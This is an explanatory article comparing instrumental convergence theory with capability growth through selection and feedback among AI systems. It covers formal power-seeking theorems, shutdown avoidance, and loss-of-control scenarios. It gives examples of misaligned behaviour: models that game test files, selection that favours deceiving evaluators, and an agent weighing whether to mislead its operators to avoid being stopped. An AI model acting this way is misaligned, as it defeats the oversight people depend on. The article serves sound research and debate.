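# Can AI capability grow without goal-directed agency? Instrumental convergence compared with growth by selection and feedback

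## What does it mean for capability to grow without agency?

Researchers who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous explain the danger in two ways. One is instrumental convergence, the thesis that an AI system pursuing almost any goal has reason to stay switched on, gather resources and improve itself, because these help it achieve the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of this thesis in 2012. The other explanation is growth by selection and feedback. Evolution produced the human brain without planning it, and something similar might happen wherever people or markets copy the AI systems that do well, drop the ones that do badly and keep producing variations. The systems could then become more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, without any of them trying to.

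A hypothetical software company keeps a hundred versions of a coding model. Every week its engineers give each version the same thousand programming problems and count how many solutions pass the automatic tests. They delete the ninety lowest-scoring versions, copy the remaining ten until they have a hundred again, and make small random changes to the copies. The average version solves 200 problems in the first week and 800 a year later.

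Someone who starts from agents will ask what the versions are trying to do. If one of them plans ahead and aims to solve as many problems as it can, it has a reason to keep itself running and to get more computing power, since both would help it solve more. Someone who starts from processes will point to the weekly cull. Versions that solve more problems leave more copies, which is enough to raise the average, whatever goes on inside the versions, as long as some of the random changes help and the copies inherit them.

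"Structural capability growth" means a rise in capability that selection and feedback explain without assuming that any system aims to become more capable. The term is descriptive and doesn't name a school of thought. The biologists, economists and computer scientists whose work bears on it disagree about much.

### Capability and agency

Capability is what a system can reliably do across a stated range of tasks, whether or not it ever acts unprompted. The range must be stated because a version that solves 800 of the company's problems may be useless at explaining its code to a customer. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) ties capability to a stated evaluation protocol because anyone can observe a score, whereas "intelligence" has no agreed definition and may bring in assumptions from biology.

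A system's capabilities also differ from its tendencies, which evaluators call propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers test items for measuring propensities in their own right. Propensities can still affect how well a system performs on a task. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a system with strong communication skills but little inclination to manipulate anyone is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skills alone would suggest.

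Goal-directed agency means choosing actions for their expected effect on an outcome, and changing them when circumstances change. It comes in degrees. A thermostat barely qualifies, because it responds to the temperature without predicting what the heating will do. If someone leaves a window open in January, it keeps the heating on. A chess program predicts where each move leads, picks the most promising one and searches again after the opponent's reply. But it predicts only what happens in the game, and does nothing to stop anyone from closing the program. A person saving for a house can pursue that goal for ten years, through changes of job and city, and will replace a plan that stops working.

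The coding models could fall almost anywhere on this range. A model that returns a short function on request shows very little agency, while one that works for six hours on a faulty program, runs its own tests, abandons a repair that fails and tries another shows a fair amount. It can be hard to tell from the outside how much agency a model has. *Steerability* warns that several incompatible accounts of a model's inner workings can fit the same outputs, so a label such as "shutdown avoidance" does not by itself show what the model intends. Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent must have inner states that work like beliefs and desires, or whether it is enough that we can predict a system's behavior by treating it as an agent.

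An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. If a coding agent's final goal is to make the tests pass, installing a missing software library is an instrumental goal, and the agent has no further use for the library once the tests pass without it.

### Selection, fitness and feedback

Selection happens when some variants persist or multiply more than others because of their traits. A variant's fitness is how much it persists or multiplies. A variant can become fitter without becoming more capable or more useful to people, and this happens easily in the coding example. Suppose a random change causes one version to recognise the company's test files and print the expected answers. That version is now the fittest, even though it programs no better than before and no customer would pay for it.

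Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies a model in which AI systems design their own descendants. If genuine capability and deception of human evaluators both add to a system's fitness, selection favours both. Without further assumptions, average fitness in this model need not rise over time. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, similarly find that when evaluators measure the wrong thing, generating more variants speeds up the approach to the wrong behaviour, while measured performance keeps improving. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of rising capability until someone has tested the models on problems that were not used in selection.

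A feedback loop is a process whose output raises or lowers the rate at which the same process runs. The weekly cull is not yet a feedback loop, because it runs at the same pace however good the models become. It becomes one if the company sells the best version and spends the revenue on computers that can test a thousand variants instead of a hundred, or if the engineers let the best version write next week's changes in place of the random ones. Feedback can also slow growth. Once most versions solve 990 of the thousand problems, their scores barely differ, so selecting the highest scorers brings little further improvement.

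### Three places to look for an agent

The question of whether capability can grow without agency combines three separate questions. Must the system that improves be an agent? Must the process that improves it contain an agent that aims at the improvement? Must the people who run the process be agents?

The company's routine doesn't require the models to plan. Even if every version only turns a written request into a function, the average can climb from 200 to 800, because the company culls versions by score alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of skill "competence without comprehension". *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) retells his example of termites, which build mounds with sophisticated ventilation although no termite understands the design. The models might still become agents along the way. If the company replaces its short problems with six-hour repair jobs,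 versions that check their progress and change course will probably score better, and the engineers will keep them. That would show what this particular test rewards, but not whether high capability requires agency in general.

Whether the improving process contains an agent is a separate question from whether the models are agents. In the example, the process ranks the models, culls some and makes random changes, and no part of it predicts which change will help. (Whether selection itself counts as a kind of agent is also disputed.) If the company instead told one AI system to design changes that would make next week's models better, the process would contain an agent that aims at improvement, even if the models remained simple code-writers.

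Lo and Zhao compare arrangements of this kind mathematically. In the Darwinian arrangement, each individual's inherited behaviour is fixed, and only the mix in the population changes. In the Lamarckian one, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In the agent-directed one, they also generate variants of themselves, keep the best and decide how many to generate. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed populations adapt fastest to a changed environment and Darwinian populations slowest. Darwinian adaptation works by spreading individuals who already behave in the best way, so it can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at the start. Improvement can therefore happen without an agent inside the process, but an agent makes it faster, sometimes much faster. The model is far simpler than a task like writing software, however. Each individual chooses between two actions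 in an environment with two states, and what improves is how well the choices match the odds.

In existing systems, the process of improvement and its product can already differ in whether they have agency. Lo and Zhao cite AlphaEvolve, in which AI proposes changes to programs, evaluates them and builds on the successful ones, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that work. AlphaEvolve's product can be an ordinary program with no goals, such as one that sorts a list, while the Darwin Gödel Machine produces an agent.

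The engineers are agents, so the remaining question is whether the process needs anyone to run it. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The company's process is a breeder scenario. It would become an ecosystem scenario if versions of the model began to spread from computer to computer as a virus does, with copying errors, and nobody ranked them any more. Capability can grow in such a setting, since brains evolved without a breeder. It is less clear that software could do the same, because current models still depend on people for chips, electricity and training data.

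Selection can also produce traits that the people doing the selecting did not aim for. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts AI with farm animals. Thousands of years of breeding have made domestic animals easier to control, but selecting AI systems for higher benchmark scores selects for cognitive ability, which may make them better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

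The coding example can take any of these forms:

| Form of the example | Are the models agents? | Does an AI agent in the process aim at the improvement? | Does anyone run the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple code-writers, random changes, weekly cull | No | No | Yes |
| Models that plan six-hour repairs, random changes, weekly cull | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simple code-writers, an AI agent designs the changes | No | Yes | Yes |
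| Simple code-writers that spread like a virus | No | No | No |

Two people can agree on every fact about the case in the top row and still describe it differently. One says the models improved without agency, because no model was pursuing a goal. The other says they improved because the engineers wanted better models. The row would read differently if the engineers counted as part of the process. Where the process ends and its operators begin is partly a choice of words, which is a good reason to ask about the operators separately.

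Published disputes differ in which of these questions they address. Boudry, in a commentary on *Evolvable AI*, accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thought that the paper overstated how near it is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeding under human control can already go wrong, because evaluators can only test a complex system's behaviour, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. That dispute is mostly about how much control people have over the copying. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) is about the models themselves. It criticises the argument that AI agents with many different goals will seek power over humanity, and notes in passing that defenders of the argument often assume that AI systems have goals and optimise for them, which may not be obvious. Boudry's criticism of the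 worry about uncontrolled copying and Thorstad's criticism of the worry about agents are independent, so either could be right without weakening the other worry.

### Capability, power and danger

Power over the world is what a system can bring about, given its connections, its resources and the permissions people have granted it. Two identical copies of the best coding model have the same capability, but one that can install software on a hospital's servers has more power than one running on a laptop with no internet connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from over a hundred experts, names three features of a system's surroundings that bear on the risk of losing control of it: how critical the processes it touches are, what it has access to, and what it is permitted to do without asking. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing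 has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

People can also lose power without any AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes this point and lists the decline of human decision-making skills after long use of AI as one way control can weaken.

Danger, the prospect of serious harm, depends on more than capability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that it also depends on autonomy, outside access, persistence, institutional safeguards and society's capacity to recover. They do not claim that every factor is always necessary, since people can do severe harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy. Something can also be dangerous with almost none of the capability that benchmarks measure. The HUN-REN Centre gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects without having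 superior intelligence. An agent may also find power useful without trying to seize it, just as Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals but he still would not rob a bank.

If capability can grow without agency, an AI system without goals could still be a threat. The coding models might become good enough to break into other people's computers without having any goals, and a criminal customer could use them to do it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, and notes that this could happen because people deliberately release highly agentic systems. But if a catastrophe requires a system that pursues its own ends against human resistance, rising scores are not evidence of one until someone shows that the growth in capability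 produces such a system.

This also affects which safeguards to choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions research on separating agency from predictive ability to build non-agentic AI that is trustworthy by design. If it succeeds, this research would remove much of the worry about instrumental convergence, but a population of non-agentic models can still vary, multiply and come under selection. Müller and colleagues propose controls on replication to address that problem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check whether the system around a model can become a lineage. The check would cover the ability to create new instances; prompts, memories or code that persist from one instance to the next; a source of variation in them; selection by rewards, benchmarks or market success; and access to resources such as browsers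 and cloud accounts. The company's coding models already have inheritance, variation and selection, but they cannot yet start new copies without an engineer. Rana and Singh would keep it that way by banning AI systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves unsupervised.

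## What does instrumental convergence claim, and what has been proved?

Most discussions of instrumental convergence go back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Omohundro's opening example is a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to gather resources without regard for other people's safety. Programmers don't have to write this behaviour in, because the robot's goal is to win at chess, and it will win more games if it keeps running and has more computers to calculate with.

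*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists the six drives that Omohundro identified. A system with a goal tends to improve itself, to be rational, to preserve its utility function (how it scores outcomes), to prevent counterfeit utility, to protect itself, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Counterfeit utility is a high score without the success it is meant to measure, as when the chess robot edits its own record of wins. Bostrom's overlapping list consists of self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

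### From a goal to a drive

Both lists rest on the same reasoning. Its steps are easier to check with an example, such as a system whose final goal is to translate as many books as possible.

| Step | The translation system | Does the step need an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a final goal | It ranks possible futures by how many books it translates | Yes |
| Some conditions help with that goal | It translates nothing while it is off, and more if it runs faster | No |
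| The same conditions help with most other goals | Staying on and running faster would also help it cure diseases or win at chess | No |
| The system works this out | It predicts that it will translate fewer books if someone turns it off | Yes |
| It acts on the prediction | It tries to stay on because that leads to more books | Yes |
| Nothing else it cares about outweighs the benefit | It has no competing goal, and no rule against interfering with its operators | Yes |

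The instrumental convergence thesis applies only to systems that pursue final goals, as the engineer Eric Drexler has stressed. Without the rows that need an agent, the argument would apply equally to a kettle, which boils more water if it stays plugged in but does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it.

Bostrom combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, summarises as the view that there is no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals. Without this thesis, one could hope that any system clever enough to see the use of power would also be wise enough to leave people in charge. The thesis allows for such a system, but implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee one.

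### Why an agent would improve itself

This account explains capability growth through self-improvement. Suppose the translation system translates ten books a day and has a year to work. It could spend the first 30 days rewriting its own software, after which it would translate 15 books a day. Over the year, it would translate 3,650 books without the rewrite and 5,025 with it, so an agent whose only goal is to maximize the total will do the rewrite. With a 60-day deadline, it would translate 600 books without the rewrite and 450 with it, so the same agent will leave its software alone. The two plans produce equal totals at 90 days.

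The calculation gives the same result if the goal is curing patients or winning games instead of translating books, which is why self-improvement appears on both lists. Goal preservation follows from the same calculation. If the rewrite made the system faster but left chess as its only goal, the system would stop translating books, so a system whose current goal is to translate books has a reason to reject that rewrite.

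However, a system can improve itself this way only if it can predict how a change to its software will affect its output months ahead, and can program well enough to make the change. A simple code-writer in the company's weekly cull can do neither, so it gets better only if someone or something else changes it. Instrumental convergence can explain why a capable agent would become more capable, but it doesn't explain how the first capable agent came about.

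### Useful, pursued, pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains an inference. Certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the two parts and adds a stronger claim, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

- Power would help with many goals.
- Many agents will pursue power.
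- Many agents will pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Almost nobody disputes that power would help with many goals. Predicting that agents will pursue power also requires assuming that they have goals, that they choose their actions accordingly, and that their other goals don't hold them back. Thorstad, for instance, is kept from robbing a bank by the value he also places on fairness and the welfare of others.

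Predicting a catastrophe also requires an assumption about how far an agent will go to gain resources and power. Most people pursue some money and influence, few commit serious crimes to get more, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Anyone who tried would probably fail, but Thorstad points out that most people also find the prospect unappealing.

The usual argument for the missing degree is that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that only some wrong goals would make a system a threat. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has a wrong goal but threatens no one. To be a threat, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs everything people would lose.

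Some AI systems have pursued the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one agent for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad grants these cases but notes that they come from very simple systems. Language models understand much more about what people want. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

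The refusal is some evidence against the picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence of how a model will behave. A model can give the right reasons in conversation and still act differently when it has a task and the tools to finish it, so its behaviour has to be tested on such tasks rather than inferred from what it says.

### The fork with four end states

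In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to replace the informal argument with a proof. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. The model has a finite set of situations, or states, and a finite set of actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and look at which actions are optimal most often.

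In a simple case, an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose any one of three other end states and stay there. Only the reward of the final state matters to it. Suppose we know nothing about the four rewards and treat them as independent draws from one continuous distribution, such as random numbers between 0 and 1. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. This result doesn't depend on the agent fearing shutdown, only on three of the four end states being on the right.

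Counting gives the same result. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, to the four end states. Six of these put the 10 on shutdown, and the other 18 put it on one of the three open states on the right. Each assignment that makes shutdown best has three counterparts that don't, because one can swap the 10 with the reward of any open state.

The theorems define "most" by this kind of counting. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and reshuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. When the environment has the right symmetry, at least as many reshufflings favour the side with more options as favour the other side. The count gives every reshuffling equal weight, which they compare to a vote, but they acknowledge that some reshufflings may be much more likely than others in practice.

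"Power" also has a technical meaning here. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the distribution of reward functions. If the rewards at the fork are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down gets 1/2 on average. An agent at the junction can choose the best of three rewards, and gets 3/4 on average. Power in this sense means being well placed to achieve whatever one's goals turn out to be, and its definition doesn't refer to other people.

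Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, with the game's ghosts and corridors but without its usual score. If a ghost kills Pac-Man at once when he goes left, and going right leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open, most reward functions favour going right. This shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, so what happens along the way doesn't matter.

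Turner and colleagues give an example showing that optimal agents do not seek power by definition. An agent chooses between two routes. The first can lead to any of three end states. The second reaches only two of them, but gets there sooner. The first route gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), yet it is the better choice only when the best end state is the one that only it can reach, which happens with probability 1/3. An agent that already has its goal may do better by going straight there than by keeping its options open.

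The proofs cover optimal policies in small environments where the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that agents who care enough about the future will accumulate resources at others' expense. They also say they lack a formal understanding of when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

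These theorems also cannot explain why a system would become more capable, because an agent with an optimal policy has nothing left to improve. An appendix to the paper comes closer, with an example environment that has five end states and an astronomical number of actions. Two of the end states can each be reached only through a single action that the agent is very unlikely to find by trial and error. With rewards again between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average. It can expect 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the end states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Learning raises the agent's power although the environment stays the same, which gives Omohundro's drive to self-improvement a formal counterpart. But the appendix defines and illustrates this kind of power without proving that agents tend to seek it.

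### What happens when training picks the goal

AI systems don't get their goals at random, so the next question is how much of the result still holds when training determines what the system does. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, start by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal. They require only that its decision rule is "retargetable", meaning that if some setting makes it choose the smaller set of outcomes, changing the setting can redirect it to the larger set. For example, a rule whose setting is a number from one to six is retargetable if it sends Pac-Man into the ghost on a one and saves him on any other number, but a rule that always sends him into the ghost is not. For retargetable rules, most settings lead to the larger set.

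This widens the theorem a great deal, but the theorem now also covers rules that have no goals. One of Turner and Tadepalli's retargetable rules picks an end state at random. At the fork it would end up on the right three times out of four, as often as the optimal agent, although it has no goal and compares nothing. If someone blocked the path to the right, the optimal agent would look for a way round whenever one was worth the trouble, but the random rule would have no reason to. A tendency to end up where there are more options is therefore weak evidence of instrumental reasoning, which shows in how a system responds to obstacles.

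Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will also be more retargetable, since a useful general system is one that people can direct at many tasks. They also warn that a trained system may not pursue the reward that its trainers used, because reward changes its behaviour during training without necessarily becoming its goal.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training by considering only goals that fit it, meaning goals for which everything the agent learned to do in training was the best thing to do. They illustrate this with the video game CoinRun. During training the coin always lies at the end of the level, so an agent that has learned to reach the coin behaves identically to one that has learned to reach the end of the level until someone moves the coin.

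Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. Training did not involve the rewards of the states it can reach from there, so reshuffling those rewards produces goals that fit the training equally well. If the agent can reach *n* states that it can keep revisiting, and cares enough about the future, it will avoid shutdown under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of these goals. With three such states, the share is again 3/4. In this model, shutdown also gives its reward only once, while the agent can collect the other rewards repeatedly. Even if shutdown is worth 10 and another state only 2, a patient agent does better in the other state from the sixth visit on.

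This answers one complaint about the original theorem, that people choose rewards with care and would not choose a dangerous one. An agent can behave perfectly throughout training and still have a goal that favours resisting shutdown in unfamiliar situations. But the proof assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training, and that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new situation. Actual training may strongly favour some of the fitting goals, such as simpler ones. And if the trainers had included shutdown among the training situations, they would have constrained the rewards that the proof leaves free.

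*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a reason why training might favour dangerous goals. It describes a system that has acquired broad goals its makers did not want and understands that supervisors penalise bad behaviour. The system behaves well to avoid the penalty and earns high reward, which reinforces the goals that led it to do so. If this happens, it would fill the gap in the theorem, but it presupposes a system that already plans around its supervisors. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead starts with an agent that does not resist shutdown and examines how fragile that behaviour is when something changes.

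### Objections to the counting

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues, and thinks that much of what he says also applies to its successors. He first argues that the theorem doesn't show that agents would want to disempower people. An agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone, and power in the technical sense would be just as useful to an agent whose goal is to benefit humanity or save the whales. Shutdown avoidance matters mostly for a later step in the argument for catastrophe, which is explaining why people couldn't simply turn off a system that was already trying to take over.

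His next objection replaces the fork's single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 end states and the right-hand side still has three, and all the rewards are independent draws, the best state lies in Dreamland with probability 97/100. By the same reasoning used to conclude that agents would avoid shutdown, most agents should now enter Dreamland. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that 97 ways of counting sheep are much the same, then we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states on each side, including in the original fork.

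A defender can reply that the rewards in Dreamland are obviously not independent. Most goals concern the world outside, and no amount of variety in the sheep would help the translation system translate a book. The futures on the right differ in ways that do matter to its goal. This reply seems good, but it gives up the main attraction of the counting argument, which was that one didn't need to know what the agent cares about.

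Thorstad's remaining objection is that reshuffled goals are irrelevant unless the agent could easily have had them. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. But his upbringing and capacity to learn made that unlikely, so it doesn't follow that he was lucky to avoid it. If blackmail and murder were also options, far more reshufflings would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

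Krakovna and Kramar's result comes closest to answering this objection, because it identifies goals that training would leave undecided. But they assume that training is equally likely to produce any of those goals, which the objection disputes. That assumption is more plausible if training shapes behaviour only in the situations it tests than if AI systems learn values roughly as people do, in which case training would settle a good deal about unfamiliar situations. The theorems don't establish which view is correct.

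### Does survival have a special place?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis, working out which choices an imaginary agent would favour if its desires were randomly selected. According to Clark's account of the paper, he found that random desires bias an agent towards preserving its desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later, but guarantee neither. He found no such bias towards survival, and concluded that we should not think the agent more likely than not to promote its own survival. He also questioned how strong the biases are and how much they depend on the method of selecting desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argued that disempowering humanity might itself reduce the agent's options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

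Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis and does find a case for survival. He models the agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events whose branches end in a finite set of possible outcomes. Each plan gives every outcome some probability, and an agent has more power if it can produce a wider range of these probabilities. The agent's final goals are again random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

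If one branch of a decision offers every option that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. If the extra options widen the range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to take that branch, and would accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival fits this pattern under some idealisation, because an agent that stays on can do nothing and get the same course of events as if it were off, or act and get a different one. Information the agent can get without giving anything up also fits, because the agent can always ignore it. So does a cognitive improvement that lets the agent learn more from evidence it already has. This gives some formal support to the idea that self-improvement is a convergent goal, at least when the agent gives up nothing to improve.

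The difference over survival may depend partly on how one describes what happens after shutdown. At the fork, shutdown is a single state, but the real world continues after a machine is turned off, and an agent might care very much how. If there are as many different futures without the agent as with it, counting futures gives survival no advantage. Tarsney's argument doesn't depend on that count, because it is about what the agent can bring about. It does assume that being on and idle is as good as being off. That assumption fails for an agent whose goals make its own continued existence bad, and some random goals are of this kind.

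The thesis could end up true by definition. Gallow points out, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that power is obviously useful if it just means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney concedes that his first results are elementary and that real choices almost always involve giving something up. He then proves that when so little is known about the agent's goals, no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts the agent's choice.

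Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can choose between two kinds of influence over them. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth should choose the first, because ruling out the bad outcome guarantees a good one, while the second would leave a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that wants one particular outcome and finds the others worthless should choose the second, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. No ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices, because they depend on how many of the outcomes the agent finds acceptable.

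Trade-offs of this kind matter less as the power on offer becomes more complete. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty has nothing to trade off, and Tarsney shows that nearly complete power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence should therefore predict more about a system with a realistic chance of dominating everyone else than about one that operates among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life. Tarsney also notes that power needn't come at anyone's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept whatever topping any one of them suggested, each has complete power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when they want different toppings and won't defer to one another.

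### Goals that take time

Clark's paper, dated August 2026, answers Gallow by considering an agent whose goal requires it to keep operating for some period, instead of an agent with a random goal. Shutting the agent down during that period reduces what it achieves, regardless of what most other goals would favour. Changing its goal partway through has the same effect. If people are able and willing to intervene, and the agent expects intervention to reduce what it achieves, it has an incentive to make intervention less likely.

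The size of this incentive is the chance of an intervention multiplied by the average loss it would cause. Suppose the translation system would translate 3,650 books in a year if left running, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone will stop it, which would halve its output on average. Its expected loss is about 180 books. Halving the chance of a stop would save about 90 books, or nine days' work. If reassuring or misleading its operators would take longer than that, the system would translate more books by continuing to work.

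Clark's agent can respond to the threat by complying, making itself indispensable, influencing the people in charge, or removing them, and its choice depends on the drawbacks of each. If people seldom intervene without good reason, complying may well have the fewest drawbacks. A goal that requires human welfare rules out destroying humanity, but it doesn't necessarily rule out arranging things so that nobody ever uses the off switch.

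The argument is deliberately limited. It doesn't apply to a goal that the agent can delegate or set in motion and leave. It also doesn't apply to an agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, since their interventions may then be worth having. An agent unsure whether it has the right goal can also have reason to defer to them. Clark says the central claim, with all its conditions attached, is nearly true by definition, and concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction."

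Clark's argument works as a defence of survival as an instrumental goal, but it also supports Gallow and Thorstad's point, because the case for survival became solid only when Clark assumed something definite about the agent's goal. How far the argument applies to a given AI system therefore depends on whether the system has such a goal and how long the goal takes to achieve. A coding agent with a six-hour repair to finish has a reason to stay on for six hours, and none after that unless it also cares about the next repair. Self-improvement requires an even longer time horizon. The translation system gained nothing from spending a month rewriting its software unless it had more than 90 days to work.

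## How can selection and feedback raise capability without foresight?

Culling the coding models each week raises their average score without the foresight that an agent needs to improve itself. In 1970, George Price published an equation that splits any such change in an average into two parts.

### The Price equation

In a population of variants, each variant has a numerical trait value *z* and makes up a share *q* of the population. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) defines a variant's fitness *w* as its descendants' share after a round of copying divided by *q*, so a variant whose share doubles has a fitness of 2, and average fitness is always 1. Copies may differ from their parent, so the descendants have the trait value *z* + Δ*z*.

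Writing Σ for a sum over all the variants, the average trait is Σ*qz* before the copying and Σ*qw*(*z* + Δ*z*) after it. The difference between the two is

(Σ*qwz* − Σ*qz*) + Σ*qw*Δ*z*

Because *w* averages 1, the part in brackets equals the covariance of fitness and the trait, which measures how far the two go up and down together. The last part is the average difference between descendants and their parents, with more weight on parents that leave more descendants. This gives the Price equation, where E stands for an average:

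change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Gardner calls the covariance "selection" and the rest "transmission". Transmission covers every change in the trait between parent and copy, including random errors, learning and deliberate redesign.

Neither term refers to a goal. We calculate both by counting copies and measuring traits, whether or not any variant wanted to leave copies. But the equation follows from the definitions alone, so it can't predict anything by itself. Critics whom Gardner quotes compare it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know this, and that the equation is valuable as a general definition of selection.

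The critics' point still limits how far the equation supports the view that capability grows without agency. The equation holds for bacteria in a flask, but it would hold equally well for a population in which every member schemed to improve itself, so the fact that it contains no goal is not evidence that the process had none. The equation does show that any foresight would have to affect either which members leave copies or how the copies differ from their parents.

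### Fisher's theorem and its limits

The trait can be fitness itself, now measured as the number of copies a variant leaves. Harris shows that selection then changes mean fitness by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. If copying is exact, this is the whole change, and mean fitness never falls because a variance is never negative. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

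Suppose three equally common variants leave 1, 2 and 3 copies. Their mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 2/3, so selection should raise the mean by the variance divided by the mean, or 1/3. A count confirms this: the next generation has one member that leaves 1 copy, two that leave 2 and three that leave 3, for a mean of 14/6, or about 2.33. Another round raises it to about 2.57. Further rounds bring the mean closer to 3 but never past it, because selection without copying errors can only spread variants the population already contains.

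Copying errors introduce new variants, but most of them do harm. If errors lower the number of copies left by 0.4 on average, the mean after the first round is 1.93 instead of 2.33, which is lower than where it began. Whether the mean can then rise depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose half the copies leave one copy fewer than their parent, 40 percent are exact and 10 percent leave one more, which gives the same average reduction of 0.4. After one round, 5 percent of the population leaves 4 copies, which no variant did at the start. The errors also raise the variance from 0.67 to 1.00, so in the next round selection adds 0.51 to the mean and errors subtract 0.4. The mean rises to 2.05, and a round later to 2.20.

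Every change in this example is blind and most are harmful, but the population still produces better variants than it started with. The example assumes that one copy in ten is better than its parent, however good the parent is. This is a strong assumption for software, because a random change is much less likely to improve a program that already works well than one that barely works. If the chance of improvement falls to zero at some level of capability, growth stops there.

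Copying errors can also keep a population away from the best design it has found. Harris illustrates this with a biological model in which fitness forms peaks, like hills on a map. Suppose two traits determine fitness, and one peak has a height of 10 and is about as wide as a typical copying error. By Harris's formula, a population there multiplies by only 3.8 per generation, because so many offspring fall off the peak. A population on a peak half as high but ten times as wide multiplies by 4.5, so it outcompetes the first. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Among coding models, this effect would favour versions that still work after a random change over versions that score higher but break easily.

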